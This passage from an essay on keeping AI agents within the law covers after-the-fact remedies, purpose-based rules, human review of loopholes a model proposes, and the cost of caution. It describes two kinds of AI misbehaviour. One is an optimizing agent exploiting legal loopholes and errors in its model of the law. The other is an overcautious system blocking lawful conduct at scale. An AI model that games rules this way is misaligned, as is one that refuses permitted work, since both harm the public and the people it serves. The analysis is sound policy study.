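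If a ruling can come only after the act, the law can sometimes undo the result. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that if an unlawful AI agent misleads someone into a bad contract, that person should be able to cancel it. They also suggest that the official actions of a government's AI agent could be void unless someone had shown beforehand that the agent follows the law. Such remedies remove the gain from a violation if someone notices it. They work for contracts and regulations but not for irreversible harm, such as the damage to the prisoner's eyesight in their example.

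### Purpose and human review

Lawmakers can close the gap between text and purpose by writing the purpose into the rule. For example, a tax law could refuse a deduction to any arrangement whose main aim is to avoid tax, rather than list forbidden structures. This would leave fewer loopholes, but it is harder to predict how a "main aim" test will be applied than a numerical limit, so a model of the law would probably have larger errors. An optimizer can exploit those errors as well as the loopholes in a more precise rule.

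Kolt and colleagues propose that AI systems should respect the spirit of the law as well as its letter. The philosopher H.L.A. Hart thought that people who accept a legal system treat law as a standard for their own conduct rather than as a set of penalties to avoid, and an agent might do the same. It might also follow professional rules such as the ban on frivolous legal claims. These ideas would rule out some strategies that an optimizer indifferent to the law would choose. But the agent would still have to estimate the law's spirit, and if it went right up to the estimated boundary, it would have little protection against errors in that estimate.

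Human experts can recognize a suspicious scheme that a model accepts. When Liu and colleagues asked the trained model to review the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37% of them as exploitative. They conclude that experts should check any loophole a model proposes before anyone acts on it. O'Keefe and colleagues also expect agents to consult lawyers in some situations, but note that doing so for every legal question would make the agents much less efficient. As with safety judges, reviewing only the cases the agent is unsure about would miss its confident mistakes, so lawyers should also review unusually profitable actions. It also matters who pays the reviewers, because those who work for the company may become more lenient over time, as clients and lawyers do in Raskolnikov's account.

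### The cost of caution

Each of these remedies can also block lawful conduct. Calfee and Craswell describe a railway whose sparks may set fire to nearby fields. If the railway runs too few trains for fear of liability, the public loses a service worth more than the risk. A cautious AI system could cause similar losses on a larger scale if many companies used it and it misread a rule.

Perfect compliance can be harmful even when the system's interpretation of the law is correct. Kolt and colleagues note that lawmakers often expect only partial enforcement and tolerate some violations, such as speeding in a medical emergency. O'Keefe and colleagues add that some disobedience is probably necessary for the law to develop. They would let agents take some actions that may turn out to be illegal, but they leave open how much risk to allow. The acceptable risk presumably depends on the area of law,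 since an unlawful tax deduction is easier to correct than an unlawful arrest.

The cautious choice is also not always clear. The company in the tax example can always claim less and stay within the law, much as a chatbot can refuse a doubtful request. An official who decides whether a prisoner gets medicine has no such option, because withholding it may violate the prisoner's constitutional rights and supplying it without a valid prescription may break another law. When an agent faces two uncertain limits like these, leaving a larger margin on one can cause it to violate the other.
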